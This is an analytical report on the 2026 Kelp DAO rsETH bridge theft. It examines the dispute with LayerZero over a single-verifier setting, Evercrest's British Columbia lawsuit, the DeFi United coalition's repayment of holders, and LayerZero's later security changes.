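### The messages of 2024

Kelp DAO's memo of 5 May, "Setting the Record Straight", included screenshots of Telegram conversations. In one, a LayerZero team member wrote "No problem on using defaults either". The team member also tagged a colleague who had mentioned that Kelp DAO might want to choose its own verifiers, and said they would "leave that to your team". CoinDesk could not authenticate the screenshot. According to The Block, Evercrest's court claim cites a message of 2 February 2024 with the words "no problem" about the default verifiers, which is probably the same message.

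If the message is genuine, LayerZero's staff discussed verifiers with Kelp DAO and did not object to the defaults. That is hard to reconcile with LayerZero's statement of 8 May 2026 that the defaults were only for testing, unless a project deliberately wanted to leave all its security to LayerZero Labs. But the message also supports LayerZero's side, because it suggests that Kelp DAO had considered a custom setup. It doesn't mention 1-of-1 either, so it amounts to approval of that setting only if the defaults on Kelp DAO's routes were 1-of-1 at the time, as Kelp DAO maintains.

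The second message could be more important because it would not depend on what anyone meant by "default". Evercrest alleges that on 21 March 2024 LayerZero directed it to use the same 1-of-1 configuration as another bridge. News reports don't quote the message or name the other bridge, so it is hard to tell whether LayerZero was recommending the setting or just answering a technical question.

Unichain did not open to the public until February 2025, so neither message can have been about a live Unichain route. Evercrest would have to show that Kelp DAO applied the earlier advice to later networks. That is plausible, because projects often reuse a configuration that works. LayerZero could answer that Kelp DAO made a new decision each time it added a network and had a year after those messages to reconsider.

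LayerZero's evidence also has a gap. LayerZero said in April that it and "other external parties" had told Kelp DAO about the benefits of using different verifiers. It published a picture of its checklist with that statement, but no message to Kelp DAO, and it has not quoted one in its later accounts. According to Unchained, Kelp DAO says that its communication channel with LayerZero, open since January 2024, never produced a specific recommendation to change the rsETH setting. The May memo adds that LayerZero's staff reviewed the configuration in eight discussions over two and a half years without warning of a serious risk. A dated message containing that warning would greatly strengthen LayerZero's case.

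### How common was 1-of-1?

Two days after the theft, the data company Dune published an analysis of the roughly 2,665 LayerZero application contracts active in the previous 90 days. In a post reproduced by ForkLog, Dune reported that 47% used a 1-of-1 verifier setup, 45% used 2-of-2 and about 5% used 3-of-3 or higher. That means roughly 1,250 contracts relied on one verifier.

*47% of LayerZero OApps Could be the Next Kelp DAO*, Loke's analysis for the price-tracking site CoinGecko, used the same data to estimate how much money was exposed. Loke added up the market values of the ten largest tokens whose contracts required as few as one verifier. The total was over $4.5 billion, of which $4.065 billion was USDT0, a version of the Tether dollar token that moves between networks.

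There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers:

- Dune counted contracts, and one application can have many. LayerZero's statement that a single application was 0.14% of its total implies only about 700 applications.
- Dune calls its measure a "security floor", which suggests that it used each contract's weakest channel. A contract with one weak channel and ten strong ones would then count as 1-of-1.
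- Loke's filter looks at required verifiers only. An application with one required verifier and a threshold of optional ones would pass the filter, although a forger would have to deceive several.
- The published percentages don't show how many of these contracts relied on LayerZero Labs, as opposed to some other verifier.

The $4.5 billion is also much more than an attacker could have stolen. It includes the whole supply of USDT0, which was on 14 networks and used 2-of-2 on most of them. Loke points out that thieves would struggle to sell many of the smaller tokens, and that lending services were unlikely to accept them as collateral.

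Even with these limits, the count makes it hard to call Kelp DAO's setting unusual, though it does not show that the setting was safe or that LayerZero recommended it. It also suggests that LayerZero's advice to use several verifiers, however often given, had not worked very well. LayerZero Labs was in a good position to notice this, because its verifier could read each application's settings on the public ledger.

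### The public argument

On 19 April LayerZero called the theft "a direct consequence" of Kelp DAO's single-verifier setup. Kelp DAO replied the next day that the attack was on LayerZero's infrastructure, which Kelp had no part in building or running.

The theft required both failures. A second verifier reading accurate data would have stopped the forged message, and so would better protection of LayerZero Labs' nodes. Neither company can therefore escape responsibility by pointing to the other's mistake.

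In its May memo, Kelp DAO asked LayerZero four questions, which yyctrader lists. The first three were how the attacker got the list of nodes, why monitoring missed the break-in, and how long the nodes had been compromised. LayerZero Labs answered these at least partly in its May report, two weeks later. Kelp DAO also asked how LayerZero's account of its defaults fitted with so many applications using 1-of-1. LayerZero Labs didn't answer that in the report, apart from promising to raise the defaults.

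Kelp DAO also complained that it had to tell LayerZero about the theft, when LayerZero should have noticed it itself. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a group that helps cryptocurrency projects respond to attacks, reports that Kelp DAO contacted its emergency service at 18:34 UTC, and that SEAL then coordinated with LayerZero and others (SEAL, 2026). The verifier had signed the second forged message more than eight minutes earlier. Unless Kelp DAO had also reached LayerZero by another route before that, LayerZero Labs could not have used Kelp's warning to prevent the signature. This does not excuse LayerZero Labs' own monitoring, which had missed the first forged message almost an hour before.

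The memo also alleged that a second verifier might not have been very independent. Kelp DAO listed 15 accounts that it said held administrator roles at both the LayerZero Labs verifier and one run by Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company. CoinDesk did not verify this. If the claim is true, the overlap matters less than it sounds, because such accounts can submit signatures but not produce them. LayerZero also lets other verifiers use its submission service, which may fully explain the overlap.

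### Had anyone warned LayerZero?

Sujith Somraaj, a security researcher who had audited LayerZero, said after the theft that he had reported the same pattern of attack to its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. By his account, LayerZero rejected the report, saying an attacker would need to compromise all of an application's verifiers, though Kelp DAO's application had only one.

LayerZero's spokesperson confirmed that the bug bounty excluded 1-of-1 settings, saying that anyone could otherwise create an application, name themselves as its only verifier, forge a message and collect a reward. That is a good reason not to pay for such reports, but a weaker reason not to act on them, particularly when the single verifier is LayerZero's own and the application holds other people's money.

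### The apology of 8 May

Three days after Kelp DAO's memo, LayerZero published what it called "an overdue apology". Much of it was about poor communication since the theft. More importantly, LayerZero admitted that it had made a mistake by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. It said this had "created a risk we simply didn't see".

That last phrase is hard to reconcile with LayerZero's April statement, which said the company consistently recommended several verifiers because a single one is a single point of failure. LayerZero must therefore have understood the general risk. Perhaps it meant that it had not noticed how much value depended on its own verifier, but anyone could look that up on the ledger.

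In the post, LayerZero did not name Kelp DAO or withdraw its claim that it had advised Kelp DAO to use more verifiers. It still held that developers should choose their own settings. So it accepted blame for providing the service to high-value applications, but did not accept Kelp DAO's account of how the setting came about.

In the same post, LayerZero disclosed an unrelated lapse from about three and a half years earlier, when a holder of one of the keys to its own shared account used the company's signing device for a personal trade. Critics had already circulated evidence of odd trades made with those keys. The Block reported that the chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, had explained the trades as tests by former signers. That explanation was wrong if he was referring to the same trade.

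Ten days later LayerZero Labs published its full report, which returned to a firmer tone. The company wrote that the owner of an application "fully controls and owns" its security configuration, and that the single-verifier setting had made the loss possible. The report described as a "shift in operating stance" what LayerZero had called a mistake on 8 May. The company wrote that it had been "un-opinionated" and had signed for whatever configuration a customer chose. This is probably accurate, but it weakens the April claim that LayerZero had pressed everyone to use several verifiers.

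### What outsiders said

SEAL did not assign blame and said it could not disclose what it had learned while helping with the response, but its advice applies to both companies. It recommended at least two required verifiers with different operators, which Kelp DAO did not have. It also warned that software that keeps running when its data sources fail may let an attacker turn several points of failure back into one, which fairly describes what happened to LayerZero Labs' verifier.

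OpenZeppelin placed more responsibility on the projects that use a bridge. It suggested they ask what the worst outcome would be if any single outside component were compromised. For a bridge, it wrote, the answer should never be "all funds are stolen". A project that asked this about a 1-of-1 route would have found the problem without LayerZero's help, though it might also have trusted LayerZero's assurances about the verifier's security.

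Zach Rynes, who manages the community around Chainlink, accused LayerZero of "deflecting responsibility" for its own compromised systems, according to Unchained. He was also among those who had raised the signers' trades. He was right that the break-in happened at LayerZero Labs, but Chainlink sells a rival system for moving tokens between blockchains and stood to gain customers from the criticism. Kelp DAO chose Chainlink to replace LayerZero. By 9 May Solv Protocol had also announced that it would move more than $700 million in tokenized bitcoin off LayerZero, citing security, The Block reported.

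Banteg, who works on the lending and investment project Yearn Finance, is a more useful witness. His findings about the quickstart guide support Kelp DAO, but he also stated the limits of his evidence, which both companies have been reluctant to do.

### Evercrest's lawsuit

Evercrest filed a notice of civil claim, the document that starts a lawsuit in British Columbia's Supreme Court, against LayerZero Labs Ltd., LayerZero Labs Canada Inc. and Pellegrino. The Block reports that Evercrest claims negligent misrepresentation, negligence and defamation. Evercrest has yet to prove any of the allegations in the notice.

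#### Negligent misrepresentation

This claim concerns careless statements that lead someone else into a loss. The Supreme Court of Canada set out five requirements in *Queen v. Cognos* (1993):

1. The speaker and the listener had a "special relationship" that created a duty of care.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The speaker was negligent in making it.
4. The listener reasonably relied on it.
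5. The listener suffered a loss as a result.

Evercrest relies on the two messages from 2024 and on later assurances about the verifier. It says LayerZero described the verifier as redundant across several locations, with monitoring and alerts, and played down what a compromised verifier could do.

The claim about redundancy may have been literally true, since LayerZero Labs ran nodes in separate regions and had monitoring. Evercrest would need to argue that the claim was misleading because a single intruder could reach both regions and feed the verifier false data without the monitoring detecting it.

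Reasonable reliance could be harder to prove. Kelp DAO was a professional project that held well over a billion dollars. LayerZero told Kelp in its documents to choose its own verifiers, and in the screenshot LayerZero leaves the decision to Kelp's team. But LayerZero Labs had built and operated the verifier, so probably no one was better placed to advise on whether one verifier was enough.

#### Negligence

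Under *Mustapha v. Culligan* (2008), a plaintiff claiming ordinary negligence must prove a duty of care, conduct below the expected standard, damage, and a sufficient causal link between the conduct and the damage. Evercrest has unusually good material on conduct because LayerZero Labs has itself described the infected laptop, the excessive access rights and the failover to compromised nodes.

Evercrest may have more trouble establishing a duty of care. In *1688782 Ontario Inc. v. Maple Leaf Foods* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada held that there is no general right to protection against purely financial loss caused by negligence. One exception applies when a defendant undertakes to perform a service for the plaintiff and the plaintiff relies on it. Running a verifier for Kelp DAO's bridge might qualify. LayerZero could reply that it offered the verifier to anyone on the same terms and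 made no specific promise to Kelp DAO. Any contract between the companies could also limit what Evercrest can recover.

British Columbia's Negligence Act allows a judge to divide fault between the parties and reduce the plaintiff's damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault. So if Evercrest proves negligence, the 1-of-1 setting may affect how much LayerZero owes more than whether it is liable.

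#### The alleged warning to USDT0

Evercrest says LayerZero never told it that relying on the LayerZero Labs verifier alone was risky, but did warn the developer of USDT0 about default verifier settings before the theft. If so, LayerZero knew of the risk and was willing to warn individual customers about it. That would weaken LayerZero's claim that its defaults were generally sound.

But the warning could also help LayerZero. Loke listed USDT0's contracts on Ethereum, Optimism and Base as 1-of-1 on 22 April, four days after the theft. If USDT0 had received a warning and still used that setting on its largest networks, LayerZero could argue that a warning would not have changed Kelp DAO's behaviour either. (Loke's filter may have missed optional verifiers on those contracts, in which case the argument fails.)

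#### Defamation

Evercrest disputes LayerZero's statement that the 1-of-1 setting "directly contradicts" the model LayerZero recommended, and says Pellegrino publicly blamed Kelp DAO. Under *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), a defamation plaintiff must show that the words would lower its reputation in a reasonable person's eyes, that they referred to the plaintiff, and that the defendant communicated them to someone else. These elements look fairly easy to prove, because LayerZero named Kelp DAO in a public statement about a $290 million theft.

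The law then presumes that the words were false and did harm, and the defendant has to establish a defence, such as truth or fair comment on a matter of public interest. If LayerZero relies on truth, it will have to prove that it advised Kelp DAO to use several verifiers, and so may have to produce the messages it has not published. The defendants could also ask for an early dismissal under a British Columbia law that protects speech on matters of public interest.

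#### The apology as evidence

LayerZero's 8 May admission may be of limited use in this court. Under British Columbia's Apology Act, an apology is not an admission of liability, and nobody can use it in court to prove fault, even if it includes an admission of fault. Evercrest can try to prove the same facts from other evidence, such as the ledger and LayerZero Labs' internal records. It could also argue that parts of the post are statements of fact that the Act does not cover.

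#### The losses claimed

The Block's report gives no total for the damages, and British Columbia's court rules don't allow a plaintiff to state an amount for general damages. Evercrest says users have withdrawn more than $650 million from Kelp DAO since the theft. It also says the theft disrupted its plans for sbUSD, a stablecoin (a token meant to hold a steady value), and that it later shut the product down.

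The $650 million belonged to the users who withdrew it, so Evercrest's own loss would be the fees it could have earned on those deposits, minus any it would have lost anyway as markets and customers moved. Similarly, the stolen $292 million backed other people's tokens, so Evercrest would probably have to show how much of the shortfall it has paid or still owes.

Evercrest is also asking for aggravated and punitive damages. Canadian courts award punitive damages to punish conduct that departs markedly from ordinary standards of decency, and carelessness alone rarely qualifies. Evercrest may have a stronger case for them in the public statements about Kelp DAO than in the break-in, but it would have to show that the statements were worse than a one-sided account of a dispute.

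#### The defence so far

Pellegrino denied the allegations on X and said he would defend himself. To respond formally, defendants must file a "Response to Civil Claim" with the court and deliver a copy to the plaintiff, according to the standard form of notice used in an unrelated case, A.R.I. OVO Growth Capital's *Notice of Civil Claim* (2026). They have 21 days if they receive the notice in Canada and longer if they receive it abroad. This period starts when the plaintiff delivers the notice, which can be months after filing. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any of the three defendants has filed a response.

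## Who covered the loss, and were holders repaid?

Holders' rsETH was fully backed again by 25 May 2026, 37 days after the theft, when the escrow had been refilled. Outsiders pledged most of the money. The DeFi United coalition gathered pledges worth more than $320 million, and Aave seized the rsETH that the attacker had used there as collateral. Kelp DAO and LayerZero together pledged 7,000 ether, less than a tenth of the gap that outside money had to fill. The recovery plan relied partly on loans and partly on the ether frozen on Arbitrum, which creditors were still claiming in court.

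### Kelp DAO's options

Kelp DAO had four broad ways to deal with the 112,204 unbacked rsETH that Aave had counted on 20 April.

One was to spread the loss over every holder on every network. Kelp DAO's staking deposits matched the original supply of 629,689 rsETH, but the unbacked tokens had raised the number of claims on those deposits to 741,893. Aave worked out the cut like this:

*112,204 ÷ (629,689 + 112,204) = 15.12%*

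People at the time, including a commenter under Aave's report, often quoted a cut of 18%. They probably divided by the original supply alone (112,204 ÷ 629,689 = 17.8%). That overstates the cut, because the loss would have been spread over more tokens than the original supply.

Kelp DAO could also have left the loss with holders on the other networks. They would have shared the 40,373 rsETH left to back 152,577 bridged tokens, and lost 73.54% of what they were owed. For someone with 10 rsETH, normally worth about 10.7 ether, the difference was large:

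| | Value left on Ethereum | Value left on another network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss spread over everyone | 9.1 ether | 9.1 ether |
| Loss left with bridged rsETH | 10.7 ether | 2.8 ether |

The argument for sparing holders on Ethereum was that holders of bridged tokens had accepted the risk of a bridge in return for lower fees. The commenter who quoted 18% disagreed, saying that Kelp DAO's own documents described rsETH as a single supply with equal redemption rights everywhere, so taking value from one group of holders to protect another would have broken Kelp DAO's terms. Bridged tokens did depend on the escrow in a way that tokens on Ethereum did not, but that doesn't establish what Kelp DAO had promised.

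Either cut would also have hurt Aave lenders who had never owned rsETH. Many rsETH holders had borrowed ether on Aave against their tokens, and a fall in the tokens' value would have left some loans larger than the collateral behind them. Aave estimated the damage to its lenders at $123.7 million if Kelp DAO spread the loss and $230.1 million if it did not. The borrowers' safety margins would have absorbed part of a 15% cut but very little of a 74% one. On the Mantle network, the larger cut would have consumed 71% of the ether lenders had deposited.

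Another option was to restore the balances from before the theft, by cancelling the stolen tokens or issuing new ones to the earlier holders. Cancelling the 116,500 stolen tokens would have left 625,393, fewer than the 629,689 that the deposits could back. But the attacker had pledged about 107,000 of the stolen tokens as collateral for loans. Cancelling them would have made that collateral worthless and moved the loss to the lenders, who had lent the attacker more than 83,000 ether on Aave alone.

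The remaining option was outside money. Another commenter on Aave's forum called any cut "a lose-lose outcome" that would drive depositors to rival services, and recommended that Aave and its partners cover the shortfall directly or with a loan. DeFi United did roughly that.

### The size of the gap

TokenLogic, a company that works for the Aave DAO (the holders of Aave's AAVE token), published the sums on 24 April. In *rsETH Incident Funding Update* (TokenLogic, 2026), it converted everything to ether at 1.0696 per rsETH:

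| Item | Ether |
|---|---|
| Backing missing for bridged rsETH | 120,015 |
| Less ether frozen on Arbitrum | 30,766 |
| Less surplus from the attacker's collateral on Aave | 12,323 |
| Less surplus from the attacker's collateral on Compound | 1,845 |
| Gap for the coalition to fill | 75,081 |

The surpluses are what would be left after someone seized the attacker's rsETH, redeemed it and repaid the lenders in full.

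The gap is within 1% of the roughly 75,700 ether that the attacker had moved on Ethereum and was laundering. The two amounts should be close, because the coalition had to replace what the thief kept.

*Approve Release of Frozen ETH*, the request to Arbitrum's voters, puts the shortfall at 76,127 rsETH instead of 112,204. The smaller number is the 116,500 stolen minus the 40,373 that Kelp DAO had secured. The difference between the two shortfalls, 36,077 rsETH, is almost exactly what the attacker had pledged on Aave's Arbitrum market. Those tokens were bridged copies, so once the coalition had seized them, nobody else needed backing for them. The two figures therefore roughly describe the shortfall before and after that seizure.

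The coalition expected to put the full 120,015 ether into the escrow before it could use the frozen ether or the attacker's collateral, so TokenLogic planned to cover the temporary shortfall with short-term loans.

### Who pledged what

The list below shows the position in late April, combining figures from TokenLogic, The Defiant's *DeFi United Fundraising Chips Away at Kelp Exploit Shortfall* and The Block's *LayerZero commits 10,000 ETH to DeFi United effort* (2026).

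| Contributor | Ether | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum DAO | 30,766 | Frozen ether, subject to a vote and later a court |
| Mantle's treasury | up to 30,000 | Loan to the Aave DAO, subject to a vote |
| Consensys, Joseph Lubin and others | up to 30,000 | Not stated whether gift or loan |
| Aave DAO | 25,000 | Gift, subject to a vote |
| Stani Kulechov, Aave's founder | 5,000 | Personal gift |
| EtherFi, a restaking project | 5,000 | Gift, at the proposal stage |
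| LayerZero | 5,000 | Gift |
| Lido, a staking project | up to 2,500 | Gift in staked ether, subject to a vote |
| Ethena, Ink Foundation, BGD Labs and two individuals | about 2,070 | Gifts |
| Kelp DAO | 2,000 | Gift |
| Golem Foundation and Golem Factory | 1,000 | Gift |

(The figure for Ethena's group is what remains of TokenLogic's total of 14,570 ether after subtracting Kulechov, EtherFi and Lido.)

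ForkLog reported that DeFi United had attracted over 137,000 ether (about $320 million) by 29 April, more than the value of the theft. The pledges in the table add up to about 138,300 ether, so ForkLog's total almost certainly included Mantle's loan and the frozen ether, which was part of the stolen money. Definite gifts came to about 47,600 ether, more than half of it from the Aave DAO.

Other members had offered less than the publicity implied. According to the *rsETH Incident · April 18 Relief Tracker*, an online dashboard, Compound's voters had agreed only in principle to take part, and the staking project Puffer had not specified an amount. Circle, which issues the USDC dollar token, was buying AAVE tokens, which supported Aave but added no money to the escrow. The dashboard also mentions more than 116,000 anonymous wallets that sent money, whereas The Block reported "dozens" of smaller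 contributors.

Only half of LayerZero's headline figure of 10,000 ether was a gift to the fund. The other half was a deposit at Aave, which made it easier for Aave's customers to withdraw but still belonged to LayerZero. Kelp DAO's 2,000 ether was worth about $4.6 million.

### The loan from Mantle

Mantle's users would have lost the most if Kelp DAO had left the loss with holders of bridged tokens. In *MIP-34*, the Mantle Core Contributor Team proposed to lend the Aave DAO up to 30,000 ether for up to 36 months. The interest rate would be one percentage point above what Lido pays on staked ether. If Lido paid about 2.5%, the full loan would cost Aave roughly 1,050 ether a year in interest.

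As security, Aave would set aside 5% of its revenue and AAVE tokens worth at least $11 million, and would lend Mantle the voting rights of 130,000 AAVE tokens. One Mantle holder called the terms a bad deal because the tokens set aside would cover only about a sixth of the loan, which was worth some $69 million. Another asked how the ether could help anyone if it stayed in a wallet that Mantle controlled, as the proposal required. The ether could not be in both that wallet and the escrow, and the replies on the forum do not address this. Mantle's voters approved the loan on 8 May.

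### How the plan dealt with the attacker's collateral

DeFi United published its technical plan on 28 April, yyctrader reported in *DeFi United Outlines Technical Path To Make Kelp's rsETH Whole*. The coalition planned to turn the pledged ether into rsETH and pay it into the escrow in instalments while taking over the attacker's loans.

Seizing the collateral was awkward because the attacker's loans were still, just barely, within Aave's limits. A lending contract allows liquidation, meaning a forced sale of the collateral, only when the collateral's value falls too low for the debt. According to the version of the plan that Aave posted, the procedure was as follows:

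1. Aave's voters approve a temporary change to the price that its contracts use for rsETH, so that the attacker's eight loans qualify for liquidation.
2. The liquidation moves the attacker's rsETH to a wallet that DeFi United manages. It leaves a temporary hole in Aave's ether pools, because nobody has yet repaid what the attacker borrowed.
3. Aave puts the normal price back.
4. DeFi United redeems the seized rsETH through Kelp DAO's ordinary withdrawal process and uses the ether to fill the hole.

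Compound's team would do something similar with ether from DeFi United. Once both jobs were finished, Aave would unfreeze its rsETH and ether markets.

The plan listed three main risks: contributors' votes or contracts might fail, the attacker might interfere with the liquidation, and the bridge's new security measures were still untested in real use. Paying into the escrow in instalments limited the possible loss from another bridge failure.

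Aave liquidated the attacker's remaining rsETH positions on 6 May, The Block reported in *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*. Galaxy researcher Thaddeus Pinakiewicz estimated around then that the fund still needed about 10% more ether to close the shortfall, according to Parameter.

### Refilling the escrow and reopening

On 12 May, Kelp DAO announced that 117,132 rsETH would go into the escrow over the next two weeks. The Block's *Kelp DAO, Aave to resume rsETH operations* describes this as the amount stolen, but 632 fewer were stolen. The announced figure probably reflects the bridged supply at the time, because the 152,577 bridged tokens minus the attacker's seized copies on Arbitrum come to about 116,400.

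The rsETH came from Kelp DAO's recovery wallet and the wallet to which Aave had sent the attacker's collateral. According to Aave's April report, Kelp DAO had withdrawn the remaining 40,373 rsETH from the escrow, so the rsETH from its recovery wallet was probably being returned there. If Kelp DAO returned all 40,373, the other wallet supplied about 76,759 rsETH, worth some 82,100 ether.

The coalition could have achieved the same result by putting seized rsETH straight into the escrow and using the donated ether to repay Aave's lenders, instead of converting each into the other as planned. Kelp DAO did not say in its announcement which method the coalition used.

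The first instalment, of 25,000 rsETH, arrived on 13 May, and withdrawals reopened the next day, Blockchain News reported. By then, holders had been unable to redeem for 26 days. They could also move rsETH between Ethereum and the other networks again, according to MEXC, though new deposits were to resume slightly later. Kelp DAO reopened while the escrow was only about a fifth full, so a rush of holders back to Ethereum could have emptied it again. This risk was smaller than in April because the rest of the money was already in the recovery wallets.

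On 25 May, Kelp DAO announced the final instalment of 20,373.72 rsETH, in a notice quoted by CryptoNinjas' *Kelp DAO Restores 116K rsETH as Aave Confirms Full Recovery* (2026). This was 20,000 less than the 40,373 that Kelp DAO had withdrawn, so the instalment probably consisted of the escrow's own old tokens. AMBCrypto reported that Kelp DAO's dashboard then showed a backing ratio of 100.01%.

The full escrow shows that the coalition found enough rsETH, but not who kept their pledges. No known public account matches each pledge with a payment. News outlets often reported that DeFi United had "raised" $300 million or more before several of the largest contributors had voted.

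### What holders received

Nobody sent rsETH holders a compensation payment. They kept the tokens they had, and the coalition restored what stood behind them.

Holders on Ethereum could again redeem at the full exchange rate. MEXC reported that Kelp DAO planned to update that rate on 15 May to include the staking rewards earned during the pause. Holders should therefore not have lost those rewards by waiting.

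Holders on Arbitrum, Base, Mantle and other networks were treated the same way. Each of their tokens again had a matching one in the escrow, and they could bridge it to Ethereum and redeem it there. Holders on Unichain and the 20 other networks that Kelp DAO was leaving had only three weeks after the escrow was fully refilled to bridge their tokens, because bridging ended on 15 June.

The plan did not help people who had sold in the meantime. On 22 April rsETH traded at $2,253, about 9% below the price of around $2,470 implied by its normal rate against ether. Anyone who sold that day took that loss, and the buyer got the benefit of the rescue.

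The plan also covered lenders on Aave and Compound. By late May, Aave had declared all its markets normal, according to Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack*. Mantle's users waited longer than most. After Mantle's voters had approved the loan, one user complained that their ether was stuck in Aave's Mantle market even though withdrawals had already reopened on Ethereum, Arbitrum and Ink.

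### Did the right people pay?

The most common complaint on Aave's forum was that Aave would pay too much and the companies behind the failure too little. Aave's gift of 25,000 ether was worth nearly $58 million, about a third of its DAO's treasury. Aave would also owe whatever it borrowed from Mantle. The gift and the loan together could reach 55,000 ether, or 73% of the gap. TokenLogic had fixed the size of the gift in advance, so later donations would go towards repaying Mantle rather than reducing the gift.

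Aave's supporters replied that Aave had made the decision to lend, although the breach happened elsewhere. Its voters had chosen to accept rsETH as collateral on generous terms. Robby Greenfield pointed out that some users could borrow up to 93% of the value of their rsETH. He thought the limit should have been no more than 50% for a token whose bridge relied on a single verifier.

That is a good reason for Aave to pay its lenders, but it doesn't explain why Kelp DAO and LayerZero should pay only 7,000 ether when the theft required failures by both. ForkLog reported that LayerZero's gift drew angry replies on X for this reason. Neither company had accepted legal responsibility, and a larger payment might have looked like an admission. Evercrest's lawsuit against LayerZero may shift some of the cost between them.

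Dean, a speaker in The Defiant's *Are Crypto Bailouts Good?*, suggested an alternative in which DeFi United would have lent Aave the money at Lido's rate plus 1%, secured by AAVE, LayerZero and Kelp tokens. LayerZero and Kelp would have paid most of the interest. Mantle's loan has the same rate, but Aave alone pays the interest.

### Would a rescue make people less careful?

Some commenters in the discussion of *rsETH Incident Funding Update* thought Aave should let its lenders take the loss. They argued that Aave has no deposit insurance and that each rescue leads lenders to expect another. Lenders would then accept too little interest for the risk, they said, until a loss came that was too big for anyone to cover. One commenter added that a rescue rewards projects for hiding their risks.

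The main reply was that Aave's lenders do not choose the collateral. On the rival service Morpho, a lender picks a vault and can blame its manager, but on Aave the DAO decides which tokens every lender in a market is exposed to. This supports making the DAO pay, since those who approve risky collateral then bear the cost. The argument is weaker when other projects help pay, as they did here.

Aave's past responses to losses don't set a clear rule. TokenLogic cited a 2022 incident in which the DAO covered a loss of about $1.9 million. Other commenters cited Aave users on the Harmony network, whose money had been stuck for years after a bridge theft there, even though one commenter put the bad debt at only about $1 million. Lenders could reasonably conclude that Aave rescues people when the loss threatens its main business.

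Greenfield and several others supported the rescue but wanted Aave to adopt binding rules on collateral before it released any money. The proposal's backers answered that affected users could not wait, and that the risk advisers LlamaRisk were already working on new rules separately. While people were still objecting, the backers sent the proposal to a vote ahead of the usual schedule, from 28 April to 1 May. Urgency was a good reason to separate the rescue from the rules, but doing so meant the critics lost their leverage.

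TokenLogic had also argued that the contribution would preserve depositors' confidence. Protos found in August that Aave held $14.9 billion, down 43% from $26.4 billion just before the theft. Full repayment was not enough to bring depositors back, though they might have withdrawn even more without a rescue.

### What was still owed in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that rsETH holders are still owed anything for the missing backing. The remaining debts are between the parties that helped cover the loss.

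The largest uncertainty is the frozen ether, because North Korea's creditors could still prevent its use after it reaches Aave LLC. The amended *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* explains that their restraint would continue to apply after the transfer. Under the plan, that ether was to repay short-term loans, and TokenLogic had warned that such loans would last longer if the money came late or fell short. If the creditors win, the coalition will have to find the same amount elsewhere.

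It is not publicly known whether Aave drew on Mantle's loan or how much of it remains. If Aave borrowed in May 2026 on the approved terms, it could have until May 2029 to repay. The remaining debt also depends on whether the pledge from Consensys and Lubin was a gift or a loan. If it was a gift and every donor paid, gifts came to about 77,600 ether, slightly more than the gap of 75,081, and Mantle's loan was needed only to stand in for the frozen ether. If it was a loan, gifts fell about 27,500 ether short, and the Aave DAO or its partners may be paying for the theft for years.

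## What was changed, and would it have stopped the theft?

LayerZero Labs' verifier no longer approves messages when it is the only verifier, a rule that would have stopped the theft. Kelp DAO decided in May to move from LayerZero to a rival system, Chainlink's CCIP, but there is no public sign that it had finished by early December. A limit on hourly releases could have cut the loss from $292 million to a few million. A faster pause could also have prevented the release, but only within a window of about two minutes.

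### LayerZero Labs' repairs

LayerZero announced in its apology that, by 8 May, the LayerZero Labs verifier had stopped serving channels with a 1-of-1 setting. LayerZero Labs explained ten days later that the verifier's software checks the application's settings on the destination blockchain before signing. If LayerZero Labs is the only required verifier there, the software does not sign anything until the application changes the settings.

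The company had also finished repairing the systems that the attacker had entered. It replaced the cloud environment around its RPC nodes and carried over no old credentials. Employees now get administrator access for one session at a time, using short-lived credentials. The verifier's software requires several independent RPC sources to agree, and the company spreads those sources across internal and external providers in different regions.

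Other changes were still promises in May:

| Change | In May 2026 | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to act as sole verifier | In force | In force |
| Agreement among several RPC sources | In force | In force |
| New cloud environment, short-lived access | Complete | Complete |
| Protocol defaults of at least 3-of-3 | Promised | Complete on active routes since 4 August |
| Second verifier program | In development | Still in development on 4 June, no word of a launch since |
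| Alerts when the verifier's data differ from other observers' | In development | No word of a launch |
| Seven of ten signatures on the company's shared account, up from three of five | Promised | Due by the end of summer, no word of completion |

Raising the defaults took until August because two versions of the protocol were in use. The older version's standard library could handle only two verifiers, so LayerZero had to move that version to a newer library. In June, LayerZero's *Ongoing Security Updates* (2026) set 9 July as the date for both versions. *Ongoing Security Updates 7/10* (2026) reported that the newer version was finished, apart from about 0.5% of routes, and postponed the older one. *Ongoing Security Updates 8/7* (2026) announced that every application using the default library on an active route now had at least 3-of-3. In its May apology, LayerZero had set a goal of 5-of-5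 wherever enough verifiers were available. It has not said how many routes reached five.

The second verifier program, called Veritas, is written in a different programming language from the existing program. The LayerZero Labs verifier will run both and sign only when they agree. This guards against a bug in one program, but it would have done little against the April attack, because two programs that read the same altered nodes would both have accepted the false message.

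### What the new rules leave open

The higher defaults would not have protected Kelp DAO because, by LayerZero's account, it had chosen the 1-of-1 setup itself. Of the changes, only the refusal to act as sole signer would have made a difference.

That refusal is one company's policy, and the protocol's contracts have not changed. LayerZero Labs acknowledges that an application can still use a 1-of-1 setting with a different verifier. Someone who deceived that verifier could empty the application's escrow in the same way. There is no public count of how many applications have chosen this setup since April.

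LayerZero Labs also wrote that its refusal would stop an attacker who repeated the same break-in. This is probably right, but the verifier has to read the destination blockchain to learn an application's settings. An intruder who could also falsify that reading might make a 1-of-1 route look like 2-of-2, so the refusal depends partly on the new rule about data sources. It also would not stop a thief who had the signing keys and could use them outside the company's software.

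Applications that rely on LayerZero's defaults are also exposed to changes in those defaults. Inabinet (2026) reported in *LayerZero Discourse Erupts in 'ETHSecurity Community' Telegram Channel* that tokens worth more than $3 billion had until recently depended on a default library that LayerZero Labs could change with no waiting period. A malicious library could have accepted forged messages. The additional signatures on the company's shared account would make such a change harder. An application can avoid the problem by setting its own library and verifiers, which LayerZero now recommends.

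LayerZero Labs also advises applications to require several signatures to change their settings. A single key had controlled Kelp DAO's settings.

### Kelp DAO's move to CCIP

Kelp DAO announced on 5 May that it would move rsETH to Chainlink's Cross-Chain Interoperability Protocol (CCIP). A Chainlink representative called Kelp the first major project to leave LayerZero since the theft, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure* (2026).

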